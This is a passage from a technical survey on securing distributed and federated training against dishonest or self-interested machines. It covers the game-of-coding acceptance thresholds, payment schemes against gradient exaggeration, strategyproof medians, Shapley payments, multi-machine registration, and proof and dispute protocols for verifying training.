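|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.26 | 0.37 | 2.10 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 3.89 | 0.55 | 4.73 | 9.1 |
| 6.75 | 6.14 | 0.807 | 10.07 | 10.1 |
| 8 | 7.16 | 0.92 | 13.15 | 9.9 |

The server does best at the equilibrium threshold of 6.75. Its utility there is 25 × 0.807 − 10.07, or about 10.1, compared with 25 × 0.37 − 2.10, or about 7.1, at the strict threshold. The attacker also does better at the equilibrium threshold, where its product is 8.6 instead of 1.0.

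A mean squared error of 10.07 corresponds to a typical error of 3.2, more than three times the largest error an honest machine can make. The server tolerates this only because the example values acceptance at 25. If the server valued acceptance at 5, its best threshold would be 2, and its utility would be −0.25, worse than getting no estimates at all. With acceptance valued at 25, two honest machines would give the server a utility of 24.8.

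### When the two sides can't agree

In the tutorial's second example, the attacker gives acceptance a weight of ¼ instead of ¾, and the server maximises PA divided by the square root of MSE. At equilibrium, the threshold is 3.75, the server accepts about one round in five, and the MSE is 6.52.

In the third example, the attacker maximises log MSE + ¼ log(PA + 0.3), and the server maximises PA − MSE. The server sets the threshold at 2, the attacker reports a value that differs from the truth by 3, and the server rejects every round.

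Without the added 0.3, the logarithm of PA falls without limit as PA approaches zero, so an attacker who is never accepted has an infinitely bad result. The formulas in the first two examples therefore rule out a complete shutdown. With the 0.3, the attacker can tolerate never being paid and shuts the system down. The server also has to know which formula applies, or learn it from how often it accepts.

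Extra honest machines don't always help the server. Every honest report has to be close enough to the attacker's, so with ten honest machines and a threshold of 2, an attacker who stayed at 2.26 would be accepted only about once in 20,000 rounds. The attacker would therefore move closer to the truth, and the new balance between error and acceptance may be better or worse for the server. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues describe one example of each. They also leave open whether the server should replace the midpoint with a more accurate estimate. The attacker would respond to the new estimate, possibly with reports that the server accepts less often.

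### Why extra machines don't help the attacker

In a second 2024 paper titled *Game of Coding*, Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali study what happens if there is one honest machine and the attacker adds more of its own. They prove that the equilibrium doesn't change. The server's best threshold and both sides' utilities are the same whether the attacker has one machine or many.

For example, suppose the threshold is 6.75, the truth is 0, and the honest machine happens to report 0. A malicious machine that reports 6 moves the midpoint to 3. If the attacker adds a second machine that reports 6 or 4, the midpoint stays at 3 because the largest and smallest reports don't change. If the second machine reports −0.5, the server still accepts, but the midpoint falls to 2.75, which is closer to the truth. If it reports −1, the range is 7 and the server rejects the round.

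The proof generalises this to any plan for the attacker's machines. Suppose all the malicious machines instead send whichever of their planned reports is furthest from the truth. The range can't grow, because no new value has appeared, so the server still accepts every round that it accepted before. The error can't shrink either. If the attacker had supplied both the largest and the smallest report, the smaller deviation was partly cancelling the larger, and that cancellation is now gone. So the attacker loses nothing by sending identical reports, and many identical reports have the same effect as one.

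Other estimates don't have this property. If the server averaged the reports in the example, one malicious machine reporting 6 would move the result to 3, two would move it to 4, and 99 would move it to 5.94. If the server used the median, two would move it to 6. The acceptance rule would still limit the error, but the attacker would gain from registering more machines.

The theorem is about influence over the estimate, not payment. If the network pays every machine in an accepted round, a player with a hundred machines collects a hundred rewards for one calculation. The attacker's utility depends on how often the server accepts, but not on how many payments each acceptance brings. A player with more rewards at stake might be more careful to avoid rejection, but the network would still be paying for calculations that nobody did.

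### From one number to a gradient

A gradient has millions of entries, and checking each one separately would ignore how they vary together. *Game of Coding for Vector-Valued Computations* (Akbari Nodehi, Moradi and colleagues, 2026) solves the game for whole vectors. The server accepts two reports if the straight-line distance between them is at most ηΔ, then averages them. As with single numbers, the server can find the equilibrium by a two-dimensional search instead of trying every possible distribution.

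Their solution covers two machines, one of them honest. Nobody has solved the case of vectors from more than two machines. The proof that extra identities bring no advantage applies to single numbers, so it doesn't yet cover a player who registers a hundred machines to train a neural network.

The earlier papers also assumed that the attacker chooses one distribution of errors and uses it regardless of the true value. A real attacker might push harder on some gradients than on others. Akbari Nodehi and Maddah-Ali (2026), in *Game of Coding under Computation-Dependent Adversarial Noise*, prove that this freedom doesn't help the attacker. The distances between reports and the error in the midpoint depend only on the errors in the reports, because the true value is common to all of them and cancels. If an attacker uses different distributions for different true values, it can average them into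 one, weighted by how often each value occurs, and get exactly the same acceptance probability and mean squared error. This holds for any number of machines and entries.

### Training over thousands of rounds

Training repeats the game thousands of times, and a mistake in one round affects all later rounds. *VISTA* (Akbari Nodehi, Mohajer and colleagues, 2026) adapts the scheme to this repeated setting. In each round, the server sends out the model and a threshold. If every pair of reports is close enough to meet the threshold, the server updates the model. Otherwise the model stays the same and the round is wasted.

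A stricter threshold keeps out large errors but wastes more rounds. The best balance changes during training. Early on, the true gradient g is large, so an update with some error still improves the model. Near the end, g is small, and the same error can outweigh it.

If p is the acceptance probability, σ² the mean squared error and γ the learning rate, the expected reduction in the model's error in one round is at least

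p × [ γ(1 − ℓγ/2)‖g‖² − (ℓγ²/2)σ² ]

where ℓ measures how abruptly the gradient can change. The first term in the brackets is the benefit of moving in the right direction, and the second is the harm from errors. VISTA, the algorithm that gives the paper its name, keeps the two in proportion by choosing the threshold at which σ² = c‖g‖², for a constant c. If the learning rate is at most 1/(ℓ(1 + c)), the expression in brackets is then at least γ‖g‖²/2, so every accepted round is expected to help.

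With c = 1 and the attacker from the first example, a gradient of length 3.17 would allow a mean squared error of 10.07 and therefore a threshold of 6.75. As the gradient shrank, the server would lower the threshold until it reached 2, at a length of about 1.45. The threshold can't go any lower, so from then on VISTA reduces the learning rate after each accepted round.

The server needs the length of the gradient to set the threshold, but the machines compute the gradient only afterwards, so VISTA uses a moving average of past accepted estimates instead.

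Akbari Nodehi and colleagues prove that after T rounds, the smallest expected squared gradient so far is at most of order ln T/√T, the same order as for ordinary training with random samples of data. Increasing the number of rounds from 5,000 to 500,000 would reduce this bound by a factor of about 6.5. The proof assumes the server knows the exact length of the gradient, so it covers an idealised version of the algorithm.

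The full bound also has the lowest acceptance probability in its denominator. If the server accepts 37 per cent of rounds at the strictest threshold, the bound is 2.7 times as large as if the server accepted every round. If the server accepts none, as in the tutorial's third example, the bound gives no guarantee. A small gradient also doesn't ensure a good model, as El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault pointed out about Krum.

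### What the experiments tested

VISTA's largest test used two machines, one honest and one malicious, to train a neural network with about 11 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Each of the 16 runs lasted 5,000 rounds, with a starting threshold of 41 and limits of 2 and 80. VISTA reduced the training error further than any of the fixed thresholds. It also did best on handwritten digits, with a smaller network, and on two artificial problems with one and three parameters. In the three-parameter problem, a fixed threshold of 60 progressed quickly and then stalled, and a threshold of 10 overtook it after a slow start.

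The one-parameter problem had ten machines, up to nine of them malicious. Values of c from 0.1 to 10 worked well, but with c = 0.01 the server tightened the threshold almost immediately, accepted few rounds, and made slower progress than with a fixed threshold of 35.

These tests compare an adaptive threshold with fixed ones, against an attacker whose utility the server knows and who plays the calculated equilibrium. The tests on photographs compare training error, which doesn't measure how well the model would classify new pictures.

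The attacker in the CIFAR-10 test also has an odd utility, log MSE + 0.00001 log PA. It would give up half its payments to raise the error by 0.0007 per cent, whereas the attacker in the first worked example would have required a 68 per cent increase. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues explain that they chose each weight to produce a meaningful trade-off between acceptance and error.

Geometry may explain why the weight had to be so small. In the simulation, the honest error is a random vector of length at most Δ = 1. With 11 million dimensions, its length is almost exactly 1, and it is almost at right angles to any direction the attacker picks in advance. If the attacker's error has length z, then by Pythagoras the two reports are almost exactly √(z² + 1) apart, so the attacker can predict whether the server will accept them. With a threshold of 2, the server accepts nearly every time if z is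 slightly below √3, or about 1.73. The averaged estimate is then off by about 1, which is no more than the error of an honest report.

An attacker who cared about payment as much as the one in the first example would settle for this. The server could then keep the strictest threshold throughout and lose almost no rounds, so it would not need to adapt. The CIFAR-10 test had a trade-off only because its attacker barely cared about being paid.

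### How large an honest error can be

All of these results require a known limit Δ on honest errors. Rounding errors have such a limit, but the errors in a gradient computed from a random sample often don't, because an unusual sample can produce an unusual gradient. Gradients from machines that hold different people's data can differ much more.

If the designer sets Δ too low, honest reports will cause rejections. Suppose each of 100 honest machines exceeds the limit once in a thousand rounds. About one round in ten then contains at least one such report, which may be enough to make the server reject every machine's work. If the designer doubles Δ to be safe, the attacker can also go twice as far from the truth, and the mean squared error quadruples. Using the median avoids this problem.

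### What the attacker can see

Akbari Nodehi and Maddah-Ali let the attacker see the true value but not the honest machines' errors. On a blockchain, where submissions may be public, a malicious machine could read the honest report before sending its own.

In the first worked example, this would help the server if the server expected it. With a threshold of 2, the attacker could report a number exactly 2 from the honest one, on the side away from the truth. This would raise the acceptance probability from 0.37 to 1 but the mean squared error only from 2.10 to 2.33, giving the server a utility of 22.7. At the supposed equilibrium threshold of 6.75, the error would be 15.1 and the utility only 9.9. So the best threshold depends on whether the attacker can see the honest report, and the server has to choose it without knowing this.

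### An attacker who plans ahead

VISTA's proof assumes that the errors in accepted gradients average to zero. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues justify this by assuming that the attacker considers only the current round. The equilibrium strategy in the earlier papers is then symmetric, so the attacker reports too high as often as too low. The researchers attribute a steady push in one direction to an attacker with longer-term goals, and leave that case to future work.

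Even an attacker who looks only one round ahead has no reason to prefer the symmetric strategy. In the first example, a report 2.26 above the truth is as likely to be accepted as one 2.26 below it, and causes the same squared error. The attacker could therefore report too high every time and earn exactly as much. If it cared even slightly about where the model ended up, it would do so.

With a threshold of 2, the accepted estimates would be too high by 1.445 on average. The server would stop moving the parameter when the true gradient reached −1.445, since the estimates would then average zero. The model would settle at a point where raising the parameter would still reduce its error steeply, and a smaller learning rate wouldn't correct this. The acceptance rule would limit the damage by capping the error in each round, but the convergence theorem wouldn't apply.

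### One machine that refuses

The acceptance rule requires every report to agree with every other, so a saboteur can stop any round by sending an absurd number from a single machine, and it gives up only that machine's reward. With the median, it would need about half the machines to do comparable harm.

The server can't easily punish the culprit. When two reports disagree, it can't tell which is false. With a hundred reports, it could discard one that is far from the rest, but if the attacker controls the other 99 machines, the discarded report is the honest one. Discarding outliers therefore requires an honest majority, which the scheme was meant to do without. The server could fine everyone after a rejected round, but honest participants would then pay for other people's sabotage and might leave.

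The same rule can leave attackers who don't cooperate unpaid. The game treats all the malicious machines as one player. Suppose instead that they belong to two players, one who wants a high result and one who wants a low result, and that the threshold is 6.75. If one reports 6 above the truth and the other reports 6 below it, the range is 12 and the server rejects the round. Under the median, as in the earlier example, their reports would cancel out. To be paid under this rule, each player would have to take the other into account, and the published equilibria don't cover that case.

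The scheme therefore assumes that every malicious player values acceptance, rather than that most machines are honest.

### A design for networks that pay

A designer who takes this view would give the same calculation to several machines and pay for it only when their reports agree to within a threshold. At least one machine in each group must be honest, and the operator could run that one itself. The designer would publish the threshold in code that nobody can change. The designer would also use the midpoint of the extreme reports, at least for single numbers, so that an attacker gains no influence by adding identities. The server would start with a loose threshold and tighten it over many rounds as the gradient shrinks.

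Some additions could address these weaknesses. Machines could submit sealed reports and open them only after the deadline, so that none can copy another's report or adjust to it. The server could pay a fixed sum per calculation and divide it among the machines. A player with more machines would still get a larger share, but never more than the fixed sum. The server should also watch for accepted reports that repeatedly shift the result in the same direction, and have another way to check the work if rejections become frequent.

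As with state machine replication, the drawback is that several machines do the work of one, which is reasonable for a blockchain that can't do the calculation itself. If a designer has good reason to expect an honest majority, a median or trimmed mean is better because it keeps working when an attacker doesn't care about being paid.

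## The incentive view: every participant may misreport

The worst-case view needs a majority of honest machines and the game of coding needs at least one, but neither explains why anyone would be honest. The members of a federated learning project are often hospitals, banks or firms that join because they want a model that works on their own data. If their data differ, they prefer different models, and even a member with no malicious intent can move the shared model toward the one it prefers by exaggerating its reports.

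Under the incentive view, every participant is a player who will misreport if doing so benefits them, so participants are not divided into honest and malicious. The goal is to find rules under which reporting truthfully is each player's best response. In most of this work, each player controls one machine, and "participant" here means such a player.

### Why participants exaggerate

Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, give an example with four participants and a model that has one parameter, x. The model's error on each participant's data is

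F₁ = x²
F₂ = (x − 1)² + 1
F₃ = 3(x − 2)² + 2
F₄ = (x − 0.5)² + 3

Participant 1 wants x to be 0, and participant 3 wants it to be 2. If all four report their true gradients, training settles at x = 1.25, where the average error is lowest. If participant 1 triples its gradient, training settles at about 0.94. Participant 1's error falls from 1.56 to 0.88, while participant 3's rises from 3.69 to 5.39.

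Chen and Wang (2026), in *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*, prove a similar result for participants who estimate an average together. If one of five participants triples its gradients, its own squared error eventually falls by about half, and the group's overall error rises.

The other participants can respond by misreporting too. Chakarov and colleagues study a game in which every participant chooses how much to scale its report. When there are many participants, they exaggerate on average, and all of them end up with a larger error than if they had all told the truth. Competing firms have another motive to misreport, because adding noise to their reports can spoil a rival's model.

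The worst-case guarantees don't cover this situation. They require most machines to report correctly, and here every participant has a reason not to.

### A charge on long gradients

Chakarov and colleagues try to use payments to remove the motive to misreport. A participant's utility is its reward from the final model minus everything it pays during training. They assume only that the reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance the model moves. The reward can therefore describe a participant that cares about its own accuracy, cares about a group's accuracy, or wants its competitors to do badly.

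In each round, participant i computes a true gradient gᵢ and sends

mᵢ = a·gᵢ + b·ξ

where a is at least 1, b is at least 0, and ξ is random noise that averages zero. The server averages the reports as usual, and then charges participant i

pᵢ = C × ( ‖mᵢ‖² − the average of ‖mⱼ‖² over the other participants )

A participant with a negative charge receives money. The charges always add up to zero, so the server neither gains nor loses.

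The table applies this formula to the four participants at x = 1.25, in units of C. Negative numbers are receipts.

| Participant | True gradient | Charge if all are truthful | Charge if participant 1 triples its gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | −1.3 | 48.7 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −9.3 | −26.0 |
| 3 | −4.5 | 17.3 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1.5 | −6.7 | −23.3 |

The scheme works because the charge grows faster than the benefit. If a participant lengthens its gradient g by s, the squared length grows by 2‖g‖s + s², so the extra charge is at least C·s². The benefit is at most K·s, where K depends on L, the learning rate and the number of participants. If the server sets C to K/ε, the charge exceeds the benefit whenever s is larger than ε. A participant therefore does best by sending a gradient within ε of the true one.

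Chakarov and colleagues prove this for strongly convex problems and add that a truthful participant gives up only a small amount of utility, proportional to ε. Both guarantees assume that everyone else is truthful. A smaller ε makes reports more accurate but raises every charge.

They tested the scheme on recognizing handwritten characters, classifying the sentiment of Twitter posts, and predicting the next character in Shakespeare's plays. For each task they combined the data of hundreds or thousands of users into three large participants. One participant multiplied its gradients by a fixed factor throughout training, while the other two were truthful. On the handwriting and Shakespeare tasks, a large enough C made exaggeration unprofitable. On the Twitter task, exaggeration brought little benefit even without payments.

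Chakarov and colleagues kept C constant in their experiments instead of using the charge that the theorem prescribes. In the theorem, C for a given round includes the square root of a product with one factor for every round still to come, and each factor is close to 2 when the learning rate is small. With 100 rounds left, C would be about 2⁵⁰, or a million billion, times as large as in the last round. The experimental results therefore support this kind of payment but don't confirm the theorem's version of it.

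### Participants who report too little

The table also shows that the scheme can charge a truthful participant only because its data are unusual. Participant 3 pays 17.3 when everyone is truthful, but would receive 2.9 if it reported zero instead of −4.5. Chakarov and colleagues rule out such a report by requiring reports to be at least as large in magnitude as the true gradient.

The result depends on that requirement. A participant that reports zero saves C‖g‖² in that round and loses at most K‖g‖ of its reward. With C = K/ε, the saving exceeds the loss whenever the true gradient is longer than ε. A charge high enough to stop exaggeration therefore encourages participants to understate their gradients. Chakarov and colleagues say their scheme can complement schemes that discourage free-riding, in which a participant contributes little but still gets the model.

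In *FACT or Fiction*, Bornstein, Mohamed and colleagues (2024) model participants who weigh the accuracy they gain from more data against the cost of collecting and processing it. A participant who would use 1,000 samples when training alone will use only 400 if the others supply 600, and none if they supply 1,000. Their mechanism fines participants who use a different amount of data than they would have used alone.

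The server uses participants' reported costs to calculate how much data each must supply. This amount is inversely proportional to the square root of the reported cost, so a participant who claims four times its true cost has to supply only half as much data. FACT, the full scheme, adds a competition between participants that makes reporting the true cost their best choice.

FACT would be hard to combine with the charge on long gradients, because its proofs assume that everyone's data come from the same source, while the charge is needed only because data differ. *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (Maleki, Raghavan and Yousefian, 2026) lets participants settle on how much data to contribute without payments. But its server weights each participant's model by the amount of data the participant reports using, so someone who overstated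 this amount would gain influence.

### Payments without a server

Chen and Wang adapt the payments to peer-to-peer learning. After each round, every pair of neighbours compares two quantities of the form

Δ = ‖θ(t+1) − 2θ(t) + θ(t−1)‖²

where θ(t) is a machine's copy of the model in round t. Δ measures how much the machine's latest step differed from the one before. The machine with the larger Δ pays its neighbour C times the difference. Neighbours exchange these copies during training anyway, so each can check the other's result.

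Chen and Wang choose the change between steps rather than the length of a single step because it responds more strongly to manipulated gradients than to ordinary training error. They also raise C as the learning rate falls, so the largest profitable exaggeration shrinks towards zero.

This improves on the earlier scheme in three ways besides removing the server. The total that a participant can gain by misreporting stays finite however long training lasts, whereas Chakarov and colleagues' limit on that gain grows with the number of rounds. Training also reaches the exact optimum even if participants keep making the exaggerations that still benefit them. The proofs cover all convex problems, not only strongly convex ones.

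In Chen and Wang's experiments, five machines formed a ring, and two of them exaggerated their reports or added noise to them. Without payments, this manipulation increased the training error and reduced accuracy on new data. A large enough charge made truthful reports the best choice for those two machines on both the handwriting and the Shakespeare tasks.

Chen and Wang exclude malicious players, who could collect money from their neighbours by always using very small gradients. They argue that a self-interested participant wouldn't do this because its own data would then have less influence on the model. This holds only if the participant values the lost influence more than the money.

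### Medians that reward the truth

Some rules make truthful reporting the best choice for each participant without using payments. Economists call a rule strategyproof if no participant can bring the result closer to its own ideal by misreporting, whatever the others report. A rule is group strategyproof if no coalition can bring the result closer to every member's ideal by misreporting together.

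The median of an odd number of reports on a line has both properties. Suppose five participants have the ideals 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the median is 3. The participant at 5 wants a higher result, but its report is already above the median, so raising it changes nothing. To move the median up, someone whose ideal is 3 or less has to report a number above 3. That participant would then get a result further from its own ideal, so it has no reason to join the coalition.

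With an even number of reports, the usual median is the midpoint of the middle two, which isn't strategyproof. If two participants have ideals of 0 and 1, honest reports give 0.5, but the first can report −1 and get exactly 0. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) describes the economist Hervé Moulin's solution, which is to add an odd number of fictitious reports.

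For a model with many parameters, the coordinate-wise median from the worst-case view is strategyproof for participants who want the result to be as close as possible to an ideal point. But it isn't group strategyproof, as an example with two parameters shows. Suppose the five ideals are:

| Participant | First parameter | Second parameter |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | −1 | −1 |
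| D | 1 | −1 |
| E | −1 | 1 |

If everyone is truthful, both medians are 0, so the result is at distance 1 from A's ideal and from B's. Neither can get a closer result by misreporting alone. A would like to raise the first parameter, but its report there is already above the median, so raising it further would not move the median. The second parameter already has the value A wants.

Now suppose that A and B, two of the five participants, both report 0.5 for each parameter. Both medians become 0.5, and the result is only 0.71 from each of their ideals. Each gives up a little on the parameter it controlled and gains more on the other, without any payment between them.

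The agreement depends on trust, because A could go back to reporting 0 for the second parameter. The result would then be 0.5 from A's ideal and 1.12 from B's, which is worse for B than if both had been truthful. A single player who owned both machines would not have this problem.

### Whether a better rule exists

In *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces*, Jia (2026) compares rules by the total distance between the result and everyone's ideal, divided by the smallest total that any point could achieve. For three or more participants and any number of parameters, the coordinate-wise median has the lowest worst-case ratio of all strategyproof rules that ignore who sent each report. Together with earlier work by Nick Gravin and Jia, this limits the median's ratio to √(6√3 − 8), or about 1.55, so its total distance is never more than about 55 per cent above the minimum.

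A rule that takes identity into account can do slightly better in a small group. With four participants, counting one chosen participant's report twice gives a ratio of 1.41, while the ordinary coordinate-wise median has a ratio of at least 1.49 when there are three or more parameters. This advantage disappears as the group grows.

Jia also describes every strategyproof rule that ignores who sent each report and meets three further conditions: it chooses any point on which everyone agrees, moves with the reports if they all shift together, and limits how far one report can move the result. Every such rule picks a value of fixed rank, such as the third lowest, for each parameter, possibly after rotating the axes. None of these rules protects against coalitions when there are at least two parameters, because different participants can hold the deciding value for different parameters and make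 a trade like the one between A and B.

The geometric median doesn't prevent even a single participant from gaining by misreporting. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give an example with three participants, one of whom ends up almost 15 per cent farther from the result if it tells the truth than if it misreports. With more participants, the ratio of these two distances has no upper limit.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove a limit on how much a participant in a large group can gain by misreporting. The proof assumes that the other reports are independent draws from one smooth distribution over at least five parameters. The limit depends on how unevenly the reports spread in different directions. If they spread equally, a participant has almost nothing to gain. If participants disagree much more about some parameters than others, one of them can gain by exaggerating its position on those parameters.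 Others then have reason to do the same, which makes the reports even more uneven. The researchers suggest rescaling the parameters before taking the median, but leave open how to find the right scale.

The coordinate-wise median can return a result that every participant considers worse than another. If three participants want to divide a budget among three items as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), it returns (0, 0, 0), which spends nothing. All three prefer the geometric median, which gives each item a third.

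These results apply directly when participants vote once on a result, but in training they report gradients over many rounds and care about the final model. A participant whose ideal model is far away may want the next step to be longer than its own gradient, so its true gradient isn't its ideal result for that round. Chakarov and colleagues found that exaggeration had smaller effects with the coordinate-wise median than with the average, but they still tested payments alongside the median.

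### Paying for contributions

A project can pay participants for what their data add, instead of charging them for exaggeration. One standard method is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. If participants join one at a time, each is credited with the increase in the model's value when it joins. A participant's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible joining orders.

Suppose that a model is worth 1 and any one machine's data are enough to train it. With two players who have one machine each, whoever joins first gets all the credit. Each comes first in half of the possible joining orders, so each receives a half. If one player registers a second machine with the same data, the three machines share the credit equally, and that player receives two thirds. With nine machines against one, the player would receive 90 per cent. The extra machines reduce the honest player's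 share without improving the model.

An entry fee could make the extra registration unprofitable. In this example, a second machine adds one sixth to the player's income, so any fee above that amount would deter it. With 100 players, however, the fee would have to take about 98 per cent of every honest player's payment, because each player receives 0.01 and a second machine raises one player's income to 2/101, or about 0.0198.

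The operator could also reduce the payment for duplicated data, for example by halving a machine's payment for every other machine with nearly identical data. The two original players would then receive a quarter each. If one of them registered twice, each of the three machines would receive a twelfth, and that player's total would fall to a sixth. However, honest players with similar data would also lose money, and a player could avoid the reduction by dividing its data into two parts that look different.

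The most direct fix is to calculate Shapley values for owners instead of machines. Registering a second machine would then change nothing, but the operator has to know who owns each machine.

### When one player holds several machines

The payments and the medians also depend on knowing who owns each machine. In the example from Chakarov and colleagues, participant 1 can register three machines and report its true gradient from each, instead of tripling its gradient on one. Training then settles at the same point, x = 0.94, but none of the reports is longer than the true gradient. At x = 1.25, tripling the gradient on one machine cost 48.7 in a single round, whereas with the same C the three truthful machines together receive 2.4.

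A player whose machines hold different data can also reduce the charge by spreading an exaggeration across them. If one machine adds 10 to its gradient, the term s² is 100, but if ten machines add 1 each, the terms total only 10. Some of the money these machines pay also goes to one another.

Under Chen and Wang's scheme, payments between two machines with the same owner cost the owner nothing. If one player owns ten adjacent machines in a large ring, only the two at the ends have a neighbour with a different owner.

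The median on a line is group strategyproof, but this doesn't protect it against a player who controls several machines. If the ideals are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the player who wants 5 can raise the median from 3 to 4 by registering two extra machines that also report 5. Four extra machines raise it to 5. The proof of group strategyproofness relies on some member of the coalition being worse off and refusing to take part. A machine has no preferences of its own, so its owner can make it report anything.

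Bornstein and colleagues explicitly assume in FACT that participants don't collude and don't know one another's costs, but a player with several machines knows the costs of all of them.

The proofs in this approach show that one participant with one machine can't profit by lying. In the special case of a line, they show the same for coalitions of separate participants. They don't limit what a player can gain by registering more machines.

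### Watching for gaming

An operator can also monitor what participants do. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's true welfare from the metric the operator can observe. True welfare is the model's value to the people who will use it, while the metric might be accuracy on a public test. Participants who are rewarded based on the metric may improve it without improving the model.

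Kim and colleagues propose three measures. The manipulability index is the largest gain in the metric that one participant can achieve relative to the accompanying gain in welfare. The price of gaming is the share of welfare lost when participants play to the metric instead of behaving as intended. For example, if welfare falls from 0.80 to 0.60, the price is 0.25. The price of cooperation is the proportional change in welfare when a coalition acts together. It is positive when the coalition is useful, as when members share information that helps them calibrate their models, and negative when the coalition does harm.

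Operators can't calculate these measures exactly, because that would require knowing every possible trick. Kim and colleagues suggest running the system in a simulator with both well-behaved participants and scripted cheats, and recording how the metric and welfare change. The largest ratio found this way is a lower limit on manipulability, since unscripted cheats might do better. They also recommend keeping some tests private and auditing the participants with the most opportunity to game the metric. Their method for allocating audits achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible result for a given budget.

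Penalties have to be high enough to deter gaming but low enough not to discourage useful cooperation. Kim and colleagues claim to prove that the penalty needed to deter gaming is never above the level that would discourage cooperation, but this doesn't follow from their assumptions. Suppose that harmful gaming earns a participant 10, useful cooperation earns 2, and each adds one unit to the violations that the operator detects. A penalty of 2 per unit ends the cooperation, but stopping the gaming takes 10. No penalty can then stop the gaming without also ending the cooperation, so the operator needs a test that distinguishes the two.

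Results from simulations and a test with pictures of clothing matched the framework's predictions. Both used simplified settings with scripted behaviour, so they show how the measures work, not how often real participants cheat.

### A design for members with names

This approach suits a project whose members are known organisations that want a good model for themselves. The operator should establish who owns each machine and combine each owner's reports into one before applying any rule. It should then assign payments, votes and Shapley values by owner, so that nobody gains by registering more machines.

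If the members can pay one another, the operator can charge for long gradients. It should set C through trials because the theorem's values are impractical. The operator also needs a way to detect members who report too little, such as a private test of what each report contributes. Contracts could cap how much a truthful member with unusual data has to pay.

If payments are impossible, the coordinate-wise median is the best available rule for an odd number of owners. The operator should look for owners whose reports are correlated, since two of them may be trading influence over different parameters.

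A charge discourages only players who value the money more than the effect on the model. Someone who wants to ruin the model might pay it, or avoid it by reversing a gradient, which leaves its length unchanged. Where such a player is a concern, a project should use the median even if its members can pay, and should keep the number of machines that count for any one owner well below half of the total.

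## The verification view: check the work, whoever did it

A median works only if most machines are honest. The game of coding works only if attackers want to be paid, and payments for truthful reports work only if the operator knows who owns each machine. A server that could check every report separately would need none of these assumptions. If 99 of 100 machines lied, it would reject their reports and use the remaining one. Registering more machines would not help an attacker, because the server would reject their false reports too.

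### Proofs of correct computation

A cryptographic proof is a string of numbers that a machine sends along with its result. Anyone can run a short test on the proof and the result, which a false result has almost no chance of passing. The server can therefore check the result at once, without repeating the calculation or trusting anyone.

The machine that makes the proof has to do at least 10,000 times as much work as the calculation itself takes, according to *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025). For a network with 125 million parameters, *Verde* cites about 15 minutes to prove one training step. At that rate, proving 20,000 steps would occupy a machine for about seven months, and current language models are many times larger.

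### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Dispute protocols accept a result unless someone objects, and then recompute only the part in dispute. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues illustrate this with a four-step calculation. Suppose the input is 3 and the steps are to add 2, double, subtract 1 and square. The correct values after each step are z₁ = 5, z₂ = 10, z₃ = 9 and z₄ = 81.

The machine publishes its final answer together with a hash, a short string computed from data of any length. Finding two inputs with the same hash is practically impossible, so a hash commits the machine to values that it hasn't yet revealed. Here the machine combines the hashes of its four values in pairs:

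a = h(h(z₁), h(z₂))
b = h(h(z₃), h(z₄))
r = h(a, b)

Suppose the machine cheats at the third step, where it claims 8 instead of 9, and then squares 8 to get 64. It publishes 64 and r. A challenger who repeats the calculation gets 81 and a different r, and objects. The referee, usually a smart contract, settles the matter as follows:

1. Both sides reveal their a and b. They agree on a, so the first two steps are not in dispute, but they disagree on b.
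2. Both sides reveal the values behind b. The machine has 8 and 64, and the challenger has 9 and 81, so they first differ at z₃.
3. One side reveals z₂, and the referee checks it against the hash to which both sides have committed. The referee then subtracts 1 from 10, gets 9, and rules against the machine.

The referee has done one subtraction and a little hashing. Each exchange halves the part in dispute, so a calculation with a million steps needs about 20 exchanges.

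Canetti, Riva and Rothblum proposed this method for ordinary programs, and Arun and colleagues adapt it to training neural networks. The client gives the same task to at least two machines, which save copies of the model at intervals and hash them. If the final models differ, the referee finds the first copy on which the machines disagree. The machines repeat the stretch of training that led to that copy, saving copies more often, until the disagreement is narrowed to a single training step. The referee then compares the operations within that step, such as matrix multiplications, and recomputes the first one that differs. With 20 copies in each round, the machines repeat less than 6 per cent of the training. For a model with eight billion parameters, the copies take up a few hundred gigabytes.

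If one machine is honest, the referee accepts its result, however many others lie. If every machine sends the same false result, there is no dispute and the client accepts it. At least two machines also have to do the work, although this still takes far less computation than producing a proof.

Disputes also take time. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues note that such systems often allow several days for objections, in case an attacker or a busy network delays them. Training can't easily wait that long. If a round takes 20 minutes, a three-day window covers 216 rounds, and a successful objection to the first would undermine all the rounds built on it.

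### When honest machines disagree

Computers round the results of their arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice, so the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, so the total is 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

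Most training runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which split a sum among many small processors. Different GPUs add the parts in different orders, so two honest machines can get slightly different results, whose hashes won't match. A dispute protocol would then find an honest machine guilty. Proof systems have a related difficulty because most of them use exact arithmetic on a finite set of numbers. Their designers have to translate every rounded operation into that form, which is complicated and slow.

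Arun and colleagues solve the problem for disputes with RepOps, a software library that makes a GPU add up the terms of each matrix entry in a fixed order. The GPU can still calculate different entries at the same time. With RepOps, training a language model with one billion parameters took 67 per cent longer on one GPU and 374 per cent longer on an older one with less memory. RepOps also covers only programs that run on a single GPU, while large models need many.

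In 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh proposed that machines calculate at higher precision, round the results and record the rounding decisions that might go either way. Arun and colleagues say this adds less to the training time than RepOps does, but produces 18 megabytes of records per step for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It also fails if an error spreads beyond the extra digits.

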